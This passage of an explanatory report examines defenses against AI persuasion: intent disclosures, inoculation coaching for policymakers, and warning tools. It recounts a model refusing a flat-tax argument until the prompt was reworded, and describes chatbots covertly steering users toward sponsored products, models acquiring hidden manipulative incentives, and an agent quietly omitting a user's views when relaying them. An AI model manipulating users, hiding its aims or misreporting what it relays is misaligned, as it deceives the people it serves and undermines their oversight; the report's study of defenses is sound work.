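Campaigns have little reason to disclose their intent voluntarily, because people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A dishonest campaign could write a misleading disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect that a notice may become less effective as people get used to seeing it.

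Limits built into models offer some protection, but it can be weak. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused in five of ten tests to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When they changed the wording to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", the model argued for it in all ten tests. Companies could also limit how much a chatbot writes about political questions, since slower, shorter replies removed its advantage over coached debaters, but this would make it a worse source of information for people who want a full answer. An operator who runs a downloaded model can avoid both limits.

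POLINOCULATE, an EU-funded research project, is aimed at a smaller audience, policymakers. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it will develop CounterCoach, a free AI coach that uses inoculation to train them to recognise and counter disinformation. The University of Turku in Finland coordinates the work, and politicians, civil servants and analysts will help develop the coach. According to idw's *EU Horizon Project POLINOCULATE* (2026), the researchers include Florian Töpfl of the University of Passau. He also co-wrote the experiment on inoculating people against pro-Russian comments.

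Officials who sign up for training are more likely to finish a lesson than people scrolling through Instagram, and a coach can give them booster lessons. The coach could also act as the manipulative adviser and then the honest one in the proposed trial. But officials are a small and unusually well-informed group, so a coach that works for them might not work for the public.

### When training has little to work on

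Training helps most when someone meets a stranger with an obvious stake in a contested question. It helps much less against an assistant that a person uses every day and trusts, because most of what the assistant says is useful and there is no particular moment when the person would become suspicious.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite several studies of how people respond to such advice. In a trial with 6,474 people, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. In a shopping experiment, fewer than one in four noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and adding the label "Sponsored" did not reliably reduce the effect. In another experiment, many people who noticed the steering chose the promoted product anyway. Someone booking a hotel, for example, may find it easier to accept the suggestion than to start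 again.

The questions in the dose also become harder to use. A resident who wonders what her assistant left out about Ferry Road will probably ask the assistant. If it has a hidden aim, it can give her a weak counterargument and leave her thinking she has checked.

An intent disclosure has to be written by someone who knows the intent. Smith and colleagues point out that a model can acquire hidden incentives in training without anyone instructing it to manipulate. A company could then write an honest notice that left out the problem. Finding such incentives requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards, by people with more access to the model than its users have. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their warning tool to run separately from the chatbot for a similar reason, and chose a detection model that could eventually run on the user's own computer. The tool raises false alarms,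 and tools of this kind still need a lot of improvement.

Covert steering has so far had little effect on political opinions, so the more immediate danger from trusted assistants may be to purchases and personal decisions. An agent that acts for its user could bypass persuasion. If a Marrowby resident asks one to pass her views to the council and it quietly leaves out her support for the closure, she has no argument to resist. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should identify themselves to their users at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, but to catch the omission, she would still need to see the message before the agent sent it.
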